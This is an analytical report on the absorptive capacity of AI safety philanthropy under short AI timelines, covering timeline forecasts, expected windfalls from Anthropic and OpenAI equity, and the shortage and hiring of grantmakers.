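# Absorptive capacity of AI safety funding under short AI timelines

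## What it means for a field to absorb money

A field's absorptive capacity is how much money it can turn into useful work each year, above a stated standard of cost-effectiveness, given its people and institutions at the time. How much the field can absorb has become a practical question in AI safety. If transformative AI (AI whose effects on the world are comparable to those of the industrial revolution) were two or three years away, a funder with a billion dollars for the field would need to know how much useful work the money could buy before then.

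On paper, AI safety could absorb a great deal of money. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an essay about a fund that supports career changes and independent research, estimates that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years of work. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for 10,000 person-years, or 5,000 people for two years. But this calculation assumes that all 5,000 start on the first day and already know what to do. Someone would also have to find them and decide which of them to pay.

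AI safety work aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Some of it is technical research. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for such research lists, among other areas, attacks that make models misbehave, sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, and methods for making a model's inner workings transparent. Other people in the field measure what new models can do, draft policy, or run the fellowships that train newcomers. Philanthropists pay for much of the work done outside companies and governments. The largest of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, which Coefficient funds. AI companies employ their own safety staff and sometimes support outside researchers. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety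 Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's model-training service. Governments pay for AI safety institutes, which test models and advise ministers. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk from the nonprofit funding platform Manifund, put spending on AI at 100 to 1,000 times spending on safety. Much more money may be coming, since Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

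### Four stages between a promise and a result

Money for a field passes through four stages. First, a funder commits it to a grantee, often for several years of work. Then the funder pays it out, commonly in instalments. The grantee spends it on salaries, computing and rent. Finally, if things go well, the spending produces useful work, such as a finding that other researchers build on or a test that a company runs before releasing a model.

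A field can look fast at the first stage and slow at the last. In an invented example, a funder commits $12 million over three years to a new research organisation in January and pays a third each year. The founders plan for 20 staff at $200,000 a year each, all costs included. They hire two people a month from the start of April, so they reach 20 the following January. Each new hire needs six months to learn the subject before producing useful work. The table measures useful work by the cost of the staff who are past those six months.

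| Cumulative total | End of year 1 | End of year 2 | End of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | $12.0m | $12.0m | $12.0m |
| Paid out | $4.0m | $8.0m | $12.0m |
| Spent | $1.5m | $5.5m | $9.5m |
| Turned into useful work | $0.2m | $3.5m | $7.5m |

At the end of the first year, the funder can announce $12 million for AI safety, but the field has gained one person-year of useful research from it. Output is this low even though everyone in the example works competently and two hires a month is fast for a new organisation. The example also leaves out the months the funder spent looking for founders and any hires who turned out badly. The lead time, from the decision to fund to the first useful output, is nine months.

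Funders can make the first stage very short. For *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals worth around $10 million, Astralis Foundation asks for an initial application that takes under an hour and promises a final decision within eight weeks. Spending the money takes longer. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals on testing AI capabilities, it expected grants of $0.2 million to $5 million, each covering six months to two years. So a figure for grants made in a given year, like Coefficient's $400 million, mostly measures the first two stages, and grantees may spend a good part of that money in later years.

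The definition needs the phrase "above a stated standard" because absorptive capacity would otherwise have no limit. A funder could give away a billion dollars in a week if the grants didn't have to do much good. Coefficient has an explicit standard for its global health and wellbeing grants: each dollar should help people at least 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It does not apply that number to AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers in that field (people who investigate, recommend or design grants on behalf of a funder) mostly rely on rules of thumb, conversations with colleagues and how similar grants turned out. This makes claims about the field's capacity hard to check, because two people who disagree about whether it could use another $500 million may have different standards in mind.

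### Neighbouring ideas

Room for more funding is the extra money that one organisation could use well now. Funders already ask about it when they assess a grant. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, for example, describes considering what additional money would do, not only how cost-effective existing work is. Adding up the room in every organisation can overestimate or underestimate the field's capacity. If three organisations each have room for $2 million because each hopes to hire the same ten researchers, the field has room for about $2 million, not $6 million. The sum can also be too low because it leaves out organisations that do not exist yet.

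With diminishing returns, each extra dollar buys less than the one before. A field's absorptive capacity is the most money it can receive before the value added by one more dollar falls below a chosen standard, s. Let V(m, K) be the value of the work that the field finishes by a given deadline when it receives m dollars a year and has people and institutions K. The capacity is then the largest m at which ∂V/∂m ≥ s. It can change for several unrelated reasons. Training more researchers raises K and therefore the capacity. Lowering s also raises the capacity, even if nobody does better work. An earlier deadline reduces it, because less of the work is finished in time.

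People in AI safety often call the field "funding-constrained" or "talent-constrained". Each label is a claim about which resource would add the most work at the margin, and a field can be short of both. Suppose a research group has two experienced supervisors who can each take four newcomers, but a budget for only five newcomers. Money for three more would produce more research, and so would a third supervisor, since every newcomer would get more attention. Once all eight places are filled, more money for newcomers adds almost nothing until another supervisor arrives. A shortage of talent can also be partly a shortage of money, because a group that cannot find engineers at $150,000 might find them at $400,000.

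The two shortages can also affect different parties. A researcher without a grant is short of money even if a foundation has plenty, and the foundation may be unable to reach that researcher because it has too few staff. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide do the job. Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, reported shortages of both staff and projects. Over a year or two, the funder's technical safety grants had depended too much on its limited staff, yet when the staff looked for what they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" projects they found.

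### Where the term comes from

The term "absorptive capacity" comes from development economics. In the 1950s and 1960s, economists wanted to know how much foreign capital a poor country could use productively, and some proposed allocating aid on that basis. By 1965, the date of Adler's Brookings Institution staff paper *Absorptive Capacity*, the phrase was common in debates about foreign aid and referred to an amount of capital. The literature review *Aid absorption* takes a newer definition from Bourguignon and Sundberg, a country's ability to use more aid without marked waste in its public spending or harmful side effects. According to the review, capacity also depends on the donors, who have to assess the recipient correctly and design their programmes to fit.

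In *Absorptive Capacity*, Clemens and Radelet examined whether countries could effectively use the money from a new American aid programme, the Millennium Challenge Account, which might have had $5 billion by its third year for only 20 to 25 countries. Their answer depended on how many countries the programme chose, how much aid each already received and how the new money arrived. Much the same factors apply to grantees in AI safety. The comparison is weaker on timing, because an aid donor who finds that a ministry can spend only half of this year's money can usually give the rest next year, whereas a safety funder with short timelines may have few years left in which to give it.

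The term "absorptive capacity" is also used in business research, where Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define it as a firm's ability "to recognize the value of new, external information, assimilate it, and apply it" commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. This report is about absorbing money rather than knowledge, but their point about prior knowledge also applies here. A foundation with nobody who understands machine learning will struggle to tell a good proposal from one that is merely well written, however much money it has, and it cannot acquire that understanding in a week.

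### How short the timelines are

"Short timelines" is the view that transformative AI will probably arrive within the next few years. Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to mid-century, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are at the early end of the range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one of them. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving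 before 2029 at 50%. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it has historically.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a broader survey conducted in April and May, gives much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% and 25% gives about a 20% overall chance by 2039.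 The median year among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, was 2047.

The same experts sounded less relaxed when the survey asked about AI's effects. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will be a "technology of the millennium", at least on a par with agriculture. That question is closer to the meaning of "transformative" than the AGI question is.

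There are good reasons to think the survey's dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. The survey contains a small example of the same error. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The November forecast also has weaknesses. It relies heavily on one METR report, and its authors, who published in a hurry, warned of possible modelling errors. Funders should treat arrival within two or three years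 as a serious possibility, perhaps the most likely one, but not bet everything on it.

### The pessimistic argument

Put together, these pieces give an argument that much of the coming money will be of little use:

1. Useful safety work needs people and institutions as well as money.
2. People and institutions take calendar time to grow, and extra money shortens that time only a little.
3. Transformative AI may arrive before they have grown, and safety work finished after its arrival will come too late to help.
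4. Therefore much of the money that reaches the field late will be wasted.

"Late" means that less time is left than the work needs. The argument does not apply to money that existing teams can use immediately. For example, a researcher who has planned a good experiment and lacks only computing power can turn a grant into results within weeks, without hiring anyone or starting an organisation.

How well AI systems do research bears on the first premise. If models can do a large share of safety research, a funder can buy work without waiting for people to train, though someone would still have to choose the questions and check the answers. In Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), the researchers Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why it could be valuable to spend philanthropic money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period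 in which AI rapidly improves AI. They also consider how to spend money after superintelligence exists, which gives some reason to doubt the second half of premise 3.

Most of the evidence available today concerns the second premise. It includes how long it takes to train researchers and build organisations, how quickly funders can add grantmakers, how the field coped with its growth between 2022 and 2026, and what happened when funding for other sciences rose sharply. 80,000 Hours, which works within the field, supports the premise in a guide warning that much of the new money "might take years to deploy". But the guide is meant to recruit grantmakers and draws on testimony from funders who want to hire them, so the field's record with earlier funding increases should count for more.

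Timeline forecasts are relevant to the third premise, and a difference of one year matters a lot. If transformative AI arrives one year after the grant in the table, the hypothetical organisation will have turned about 2% of its $12 million into useful work. The share rises to 29% after two years and 63% after three.

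## How much money is coming and when it can be spent

Most of the money that might soon reach AI safety is still in Anthropic and OpenAI shares. Anthropic's founders and staff, a fund the company is setting up, and the charity that controls OpenAI hold or expect shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and much of this is meant for good causes. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. It starts from Coefficient Giving's grants, which came to over $6 billion across all causes, more than half of it outside AI safety. Coefficient supplied well over half of the field's funding through 2024, so other donors cannot have added much. The Associated Press reports that Coefficient has given more than $8 billion since 2014, so the true total may be somewhat higher, but not several times higher.

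### What the donors hold

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. Trading opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. By the close on 20 November the price had fallen to $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At that price, the company's 13.4 billion outstanding shares were worth about $1.2 trillion.

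Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to an Associated Press report carried by KQED. They were worth about $150 billion when trading opened and $119 billion at the close on 20 November. That $31 billion drop is more than six times 80,000 Hours' estimate of all the money philanthropists had ever given to AI safety. In January, when investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion, Fortune (2026) put the pledge at tens of billions of dollars.

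Anthropic's 5,300 employees may also give a lot, because the company matches their gifts of shares. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that roughly half take part and that early hires could get a three-to-one match. At that rate, a $1 million gift of shares would result in $4 million for charity, including the match. Anthropic matches gifts with Class N stock, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as non-voting stock that generally converts to ordinary shares when the holder sells it to an outsider. A charity should therefore be able to turn it into cash.

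Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve, according to its October announcement, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Those shares are worth about $56 billion at the offering price. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so it will not have to follow the US rule that private foundations distribute about 5% of their assets a year.

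OpenAI's counterpart is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 ($140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Other estimates range from $130 billion to $220 billion, depending on the valuation of OpenAI, which has no public share price. The Foundation has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", according to 产经前哨's *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？* (2026).

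### The estimate of $37 billion a year

The best-known estimate of what all this could mean per year comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools of money at May's valuations:

- The OpenAI Foundation has 26% of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's co-founders have about 13% of a company worth $900 billion and have pledged 80% of that, or about $90 billion.
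- Anthropic's employees have about $60 billion set aside for charity. This figure scales up someone else's estimate of $20–40 billion, made when the company was worth $350 billion.

The total is $370 billion. Ransohoff assumed that the donors would want to spend 10% of it a year, or $37 billion. She reached her upper figure of roughly $100 billion a year by assuming that both companies double in value and that the donors, worried about AI, aim to spend 15%. For scale, Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity.

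She calls the result "intended" spending and says that actual spending could be much lower if donors cannot find enough projects they like. The estimate covers all causes, but if a seventh of the $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive more in one year than the $5 billion that 80,000 Hours gives as an upper limit for all past AI safety philanthropy.

November's share price supports the Anthropic half of Ransohoff's calculation. She listed a delayed stock market debut among the risks, but Anthropic has since gone public at a higher valuation than she assumed. She also left out the Public Benefit Fund, which did not yet exist when she wrote.

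The yearly rate is less certain. She defends 10% on the grounds that foundations pay out 5–9% of their assets a year on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%, but those averages come from institutions that already have staff and habits of giving. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* calls a rate of around 10% "not a crazy assumption", but warns that the valuations and the speed of giving are so uncertain that a single figure hides a very wide range. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), from the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, recalls similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's donations, and predicts that this wave too will change less than people expect.

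### Why the money will arrive late

Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, KQED reports. The reason is the lock-up, an agreement that restricts when existing shareholders can sell after a company goes public, which in this case ends in stages. On the first day of trading, employees, former employees and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $28 billion at the 20 November price. By 2 February the total released will reach 1.6 billion, about 12% of the company. Another 1.7 billion will be released just after the annual results, and more over the next year. MarketWatch took these figures from the prospectus. The later releases also include investors' shares, so only some of those shares belong to likely donors.

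A few months' difference in timing matters. Suppose an employee's shares become available in April 2027 and the money goes immediately to an organisation like the hypothetical one in the first section, which has a nine-month lead time. The organisation would produce its first useful work in January 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher before then.

Existing funders can shorten the wait by spending their own money before new donors arrive. Coefficient did this for global health in July, when it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds highly cost-effective charities, to $1 billion. Coefficient said it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". A safety funder could do the same, provided it has the money now and can bear the loss if the new donors never appear.

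Some of the money will then sit in donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity set up to hold such accounts. The donor puts in cash or shares, takes the tax deduction that year and later recommends which charities should receive grants. The donor cannot take the money back, which makes it more secure than a pledge, but American law sets no deadline for granting it. At Ransohoff's average payout of 20–25% a year, and ignoring investment growth, 36–44% of a deposit would reach working charities within two years. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a provider that Anthropic works with, expects employees of AI companies to give faster than earlier donors did. He has a commercial interest in these accounts, but his reason, that these employees see AI's effects every day, is plausible.

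The OpenAI Foundation has no lock-up, but its giving still started slowly. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. It has since sped up considerably. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, says the Foundation approved $1 billion in commitments over the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million. Those commitments amount to $1.5 billion a year, about 0.9% of its assets. At that rate, the Foundation would take nearly 17 years to fulfil its $25 billion commitment. It also has no legal minimum for how much it must give, according to 产经前哨.

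The co-founders' pledges are not legally binding. The philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he thinks the sense of peril around AI should give this group more urgency. Their shares may also lose value before they can sell them. The stock of the AI chip maker Cerebras recently dropped sharply in the six months after its debut, which hurt employees who had held on to their shares, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Anthropic's lockup releases could also push its price down, since they will put far more shares on the market than the offering did.

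### Competition from other causes

AI safety is one of many causes these donors care about. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings influence many of them, calls the windfall a "once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. Animal welfare groups expect a share too. The US Treasury Secretary says at least one Anthropic co-founder is about to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Global health charities have an advantage in competing for this money because they can often point to measured results and programmes that are ready to grow. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), a series from the Center for Global Development, recommends malaria bed nets and treatment for severe wasting, among other things.

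The two large institutional pools may also do less for outside safety groups than their size suggests. The OpenAI Foundation's website lists three initial priority programmes, including one for life sciences and one for AI resilience. The AI resilience programme covers "practical technical solutions" for increasing AI's benefits as well as reducing its risks. Anthropic says its safety and interpretability research will stay in-house, and the only use it describes for the Public Benefit Fund is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which excludes some AI policy work.

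80,000 Hours says that hundreds of people at the two companies are concerned about AI safety. Individual donors are therefore a more likely source of safety funding than the two institutions, at least relative to how much money each holds.

### An illustrative range

A simple calculation shows how much these uncertainties matter. Yearly AI safety funding equals total charitable assets, times the share donors spend each year, times the share of that spending that goes to AI safety.

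The assets counted here total $409 billion, or roughly $400 billion: $167 billion at the OpenAI Foundation, $112 billion from Anthropic's co-founders, $56 billion in the Public Benefit Fund and $74 billion from employees, which is Ransohoff's $60 billion adjusted to the offering price. The table uses two spending rates, Ransohoff's 10% and 1%, which is close to the OpenAI Foundation's recent rate of commitments. The safety shares are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts.

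| Share of spending that goes to AI safety | Donors spend 1% of assets a year | Donors spend 10% of assets a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low (2%) | $80 million | $800 million |
| Middle (10%) | $400 million | $4 billion |
| High (25%) | $1 billion | $10 billion |

A share of 25% would be high for donors with so many interests. Even Coefficient, the field's largest funder, has given more than half of its money to other causes.

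The largest figure in the table is 125 times the smallest. At the low share and slow rate, the new donors would add less than a tenth of the $1 billion or more that Coefficient plans to give in 2026. At the middle share and fast rate, they would add four times as much as Coefficient every year. The spending rate makes almost as much difference as the share, though funders tend to argue about the share.

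The slow column is probably the better guide for 2027. The lock-up covers much of the year, the Public Benefit Fund still needs stockholders' approval, and new donors will have trouble finding advisers. Spending could move towards the fast column in 2028 if the co-founders sell steadily and share prices hold. A middle estimate would then be several hundred million dollars of new safety money in 2027, the year that matters most on short timelines, and perhaps a few billion a year after that.

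### If the windfall does not come

Safety organisations could harm themselves by counting on this money before they receive it. A group that doubles its staff because it expects new donors may have to dismiss the new hires a year later if the money doesn't arrive, and some of them will have left secure jobs. AI safety already had one such shock in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

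Having two companies behind the money gives only limited protection, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products and depend on the same optimism about AI. One piece of bad news could cut the value of both. If both lost half their value, every figure in the table would halve, even if the donors remained just as generous.

AI shares will probably be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when the least time remains to spend the money. If progress stalls, the donors will have less to give, but organisations will have more years to grow. A funder who multiplies an average inflow by an average number of remaining years will therefore tend to overestimate how much the field can spend in time.

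## The people who decide on grants

However much money the new donors set aside, a small number of people have to decide who receives it. In passive grantmaking, a funder's staff assess proposals that applicants send in. In active grantmaking, they identify a missing project, find a founder for it and help it start, which takes much more of their time per dollar granted.

### From first contact to payment

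Coefficient's call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, is an example of the passive route. Applicants spent up to an hour on a short expression of interest. Coefficient aimed to reply within three weeks and usually asked promising applicants for a full proposal, which took another two to six hours. It then aimed to decide within three more weeks which proposals a grantmaker should investigate in depth.

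Grantmakers spend a lot of time on proposals they don't fund. A single call for proposals can bring in 500 projects, according to 80,000 Hours, and one grantmaker described his job as looking for the fact that would let him say no fastest. Writing the call also takes time. In *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the research training programme MATS tells prospective junior grantmakers that drafting a section of a call usually involves a long literature review and conversations with many outsiders.

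According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, while complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. The investigator asks what the work would achieve, what could go wrong and what the applicant would do with a larger or smaller grant. The applicant can't answer all of these questions. 80,000 Hours describes a composite of real applicants whose last project fell apart because they screamed at their staff, and who has since had anger management training. To find out whether the training worked, the investigator has to talk to the applicant's current colleagues.

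The investigator can also change the proposal. Hazell describes asking applicants to expand one part of a budget and shrink another, to hire for a role they hadn't considered, or to reach certain milestones before the second half of the money arrives.

Next, the investigator writes up the case for the grant, and a manager and senior leaders decide, often within a week or two. The foundation or fund that holds the money then does its own legal checks. These almost never stop a grant, but they delay it. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and 76 days for foreign universities. With all stages included, an American nonprofit could expect its money roughly two to four months after the investigation began, and a foreign university roughly four to six months after.

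After payment, the investigator typically checks in every six months and investigates again before renewing the grant. Grantmakers also do a lot of work that isn't tied to a particular grant. Hazell guessed that he had spent a third of his time at Coefficient on work such as advising grantees, hiring colleagues and writing strategy memos.

### Projects that nobody has proposed

Passive grantmaking can only support projects that somebody already wants to run. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a post by the head of Coefficient's AI governance team, describes how active grantmakers fill the gaps. They work out what a missing organisation should do, headhunt a founder, and persuade that person to take the money and build it. The post's examples include technology for verifying international AI treaties and software to help companies block attempts to steal their models.

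A grantmaker who wants someone to start a treaty verification project has to learn enough about the subject to describe the project, meet possible founders and persuade one of them to leave a good job. Any of these steps can fail after weeks of work. With an open call, applicants have already done most of this work unpaid.

Sometimes a grantmaker only has to enlarge an existing idea. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) recalls that Jason Gross asked for $10,000 for computing to run an experiment. Mendel, who makes technical safety grants at Coefficient, encouraged Gross to plan something more ambitious and eventually gave $1 million to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal. They later founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct, and say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

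An invented example shows how much the mix of work affects the money a grantmaker moves. Suppose the grantmaker works 1,800 hours a year and, like Hazell, spends a third of them on other things, which leaves 1,200 hours for grants. The hours in the table include time spent on proposals and founder searches that don't lead to a grant.

| How the grantmaker spends the year | Hours per grant | Size of grant | Grants made | Money moved |
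|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing grants to known organisations | 40 | $3m | 30 | $90m |
| Assessing new proposals | 60 | $1m | 20 | $20m |
| Starting new organisations | 300 | $2m | 4 | $8m |

Renewals move eleven times as much money as new organisations. But there are only so many good renewals, and some need hardly any investigation, so grantmakers usually choose between new proposals and new organisations. For an hour of active grantmaking to do as much good as an hour spent on new proposals, each dollar it moves has to do 2.5 times as much good.

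Coefficient is trying to overcome this sort of obstacle through active grantmaking. When it closed the governance call, it said it wanted to put more staff time into finding and filling critical gaps. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient who posts as lukeprog, explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that good applications for many of those gaps had never arrived. He added that he would rather have enough staff for both open calls and active grantmaking.

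The Cooperative AI Foundation had a similar problem with waiting for applications. In *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, it reported spending less than half of its 2024 grant budget because it had attracted too few strong proposals. Several applicants it had rejected with encouragement and feedback never applied again.

It is harder to tell how well active grantmaking works. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Aaron Scher called this the key question about the value of extra grantmakers and said he had seen no evidence that would justify confidence. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to publish. Coefficient's staff chose the public examples, such as Theorem, because they went well. Outsiders would also need to know how many searches ended without a founder and how many of the new organisations did badly.

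### What one more grantmaker adds

In March 2026, Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar positions raises it to perhaps 70 to 90. Even this rough estimate shows how few people do this work. If 30 to 60 people directed $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average.

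Muehlhauser claimed in May that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. In announcing the same hiring round, Coefficient gave a lower figure, an average of more than $10 million a year per grantmaker, but said many move over $50 million in their first year.

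If a newcomer recommends $30 million of grants, the field doesn't necessarily gain $30 million, because colleagues might have made the best of those grants anyway. The figure also seems high for the work Muehlhauser planned for the new staff. He expected his own team to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which usually move the least money per hour. To reach $30 million each, they would have to start some very large organisations or handle some large renewals on the side.

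Muehlhauser's argument about the harm from delay is stronger. In the first section's example, the new organisation produced less than half as much useful work in two years as in three. If transformative AI is three years away, delaying the organisation's grant by a year would therefore reduce its useful work by more than half.

The best evidence that more grantmakers lead to more good grants comes from Coefficient's technical safety team. In November 2025 Mendel reported that the team had made $40 million of grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. Its headcount had tripled in the past year, and the team thought that impact per dollar had "stayed about the same". Mendel's account suggests that good projects had been going unfunded, because impact per dollar should have fallen if the extra money had gone to steadily worse projects.

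The staff and the grants grew together, though, so it is hard to know how much of the growth in grants came from the new staff. A larger budget could have led Coefficient both to hire more people and to make more grants. The people who chose the grants also judged their impact, in a post meant to recruit colleagues.

Their judgement is still worth something, because grantmakers see private results and rejected proposals that outsiders don't, and they would probably notice if they were running out of good projects to fund. But many of the projects they funded in 2025 can't have finished by that November, so the team was largely reporting its expectations. A grant's value can take years to appear. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS. An assessment a year later would have missed most of that grant's value, since MATS has grown from five fellows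 in its first cohort to around 100 in each cohort now.

Coefficient could test its judgement better by recording a score when it approves each grant and later asking outside researchers to score the finished work without knowing which year's budget paid for it. For now, Mendel's report is good evidence that the team more than tripled its grants without feeling that it had lowered its standards, but weaker evidence of what would happen if its grants tripled again.

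### Doubts about the shortage

Some readers of Muehlhauser's post doubted that Coefficient needed more grantmakers to spend its money. Scott Alexander, a writer, named five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study the dangerous behaviour and abilities of AI systems; MATS, which trains researchers; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. Alexander sometimes works as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose temporary staff move millions of dollars to groups like these after investigating for a month or two. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this approach works, and that SFF should stop using it if it doesn't.

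Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can be short of money for several reasons. It may be trying to depend less on Coefficient. Its extra projects may be useful but fall below Coefficient's standard. It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or it may be waiting for an investigator to have time.

The point about standards is a fair answer, because Alexander claimed only that the grants would do more good than harm, and Coefficient requires much more. But his complaint is still valid when an organisation is waiting for a busy investigator. Coefficient already knew these groups well and could have used that knowledge to top up their grants. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that it had funded almost all of them, most within the past year.

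Coefficient's recent renewals also suggest that established organisations can use much more money. Coefficient recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch's renewal is more than double what Coefficient had given it over the previous four years.

Muehlhauser's answer about SFF was less convincing. He guessed that Coefficient would happily fund many of SFF's grantees, and said that what he knew about some of the others made him doubt them. The commenter Larks replied that Coefficient should tell SFF which applicants it would fund and which it had doubts about. That would take much less time than hiring a grantmaker, and SFF could then fund groups that Coefficient would not.

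Marcus Abramovitch tried to settle the matter by estimating the number of AI safety workers per grantmaker. He extrapolated from an earlier estimate to get about 1,400 full-time workers and took Hazell's post to imply about 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten staff, there are fewer than three organisations per grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 also work for companies or governments and need no grant.

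A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as cb replied that 1,400 was probably too low and, more importantly, that it counted the wrong people, because grantmakers also deal with people who could be working on AI safety if they had funding. This is a good reply to the arithmetic, since a grantmaker's workload depends on how many proposals arrive and how many projects need a founder, and the number of people already employed is a poor guide to either. That number also depends partly on past grantmaking, because grants create many of the jobs, as Hazell noted when another reader raised a similar ratio.

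The reply does less to answer the worry behind the arithmetic. Abramovitch suspects that grantmakers are more talented than the average person they fund, and suggested that some of them should run projects if money is plentiful and projects are scarce. A commenter called Buhl, who has done some work with incubators, thinks founding one organisation yourself is usually better than getting other people to found a couple, because it is hard to pass on a vision. Whether a grantmaker should leave depends on how often their founder searches succeed. Someone who can launch four good organisations a year, as in the table, should probably stay, while someone who manages a single launch in two years might do more good by leaving to run it.

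### Why hiring is slow

Salaries are not the obstacle. In November 2025 Coefficient advertised technical AI safety grantmaking jobs, from senior program associate to senior program officer, with starting pay from about $126,000 to $287,000. The top salary is less than 1% of the $30 million that Muehlhauser expects a new hire to direct.

Coefficient does not lack applicants either. Over 1,500 people applied in the spring 2026 round, according to a rejection email one of them posted under Muehlhauser's article. Some readers were angry because Muehlhauser had written in May that Coefficient was extending the deadline for lack of applications.

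Coefficient has trouble finding people who meet its standard. For technical grants, Mendel's team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most such people would rather stay in research. When Mendel got his own offer, Coefficient told him it had nobody else left to offer the job to.

Funders also hesitate to trust new people with large sums. Hazell compares grantmaking with research, where a manager can check a new employee's work before it is shared. A busy manager finds it much harder to check a recommendation to spend $5 million, because the reasons may come from dozens of conversations the manager didn't hear.

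Experienced managers are scarce as well. Muehlhauser says that people straight out of university have done well as grantmakers and moved a lot of money in their first 18 months, but that a team can take on only so many before it needs more managers. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* likewise describes leadership capacity as an increasingly important constraint.

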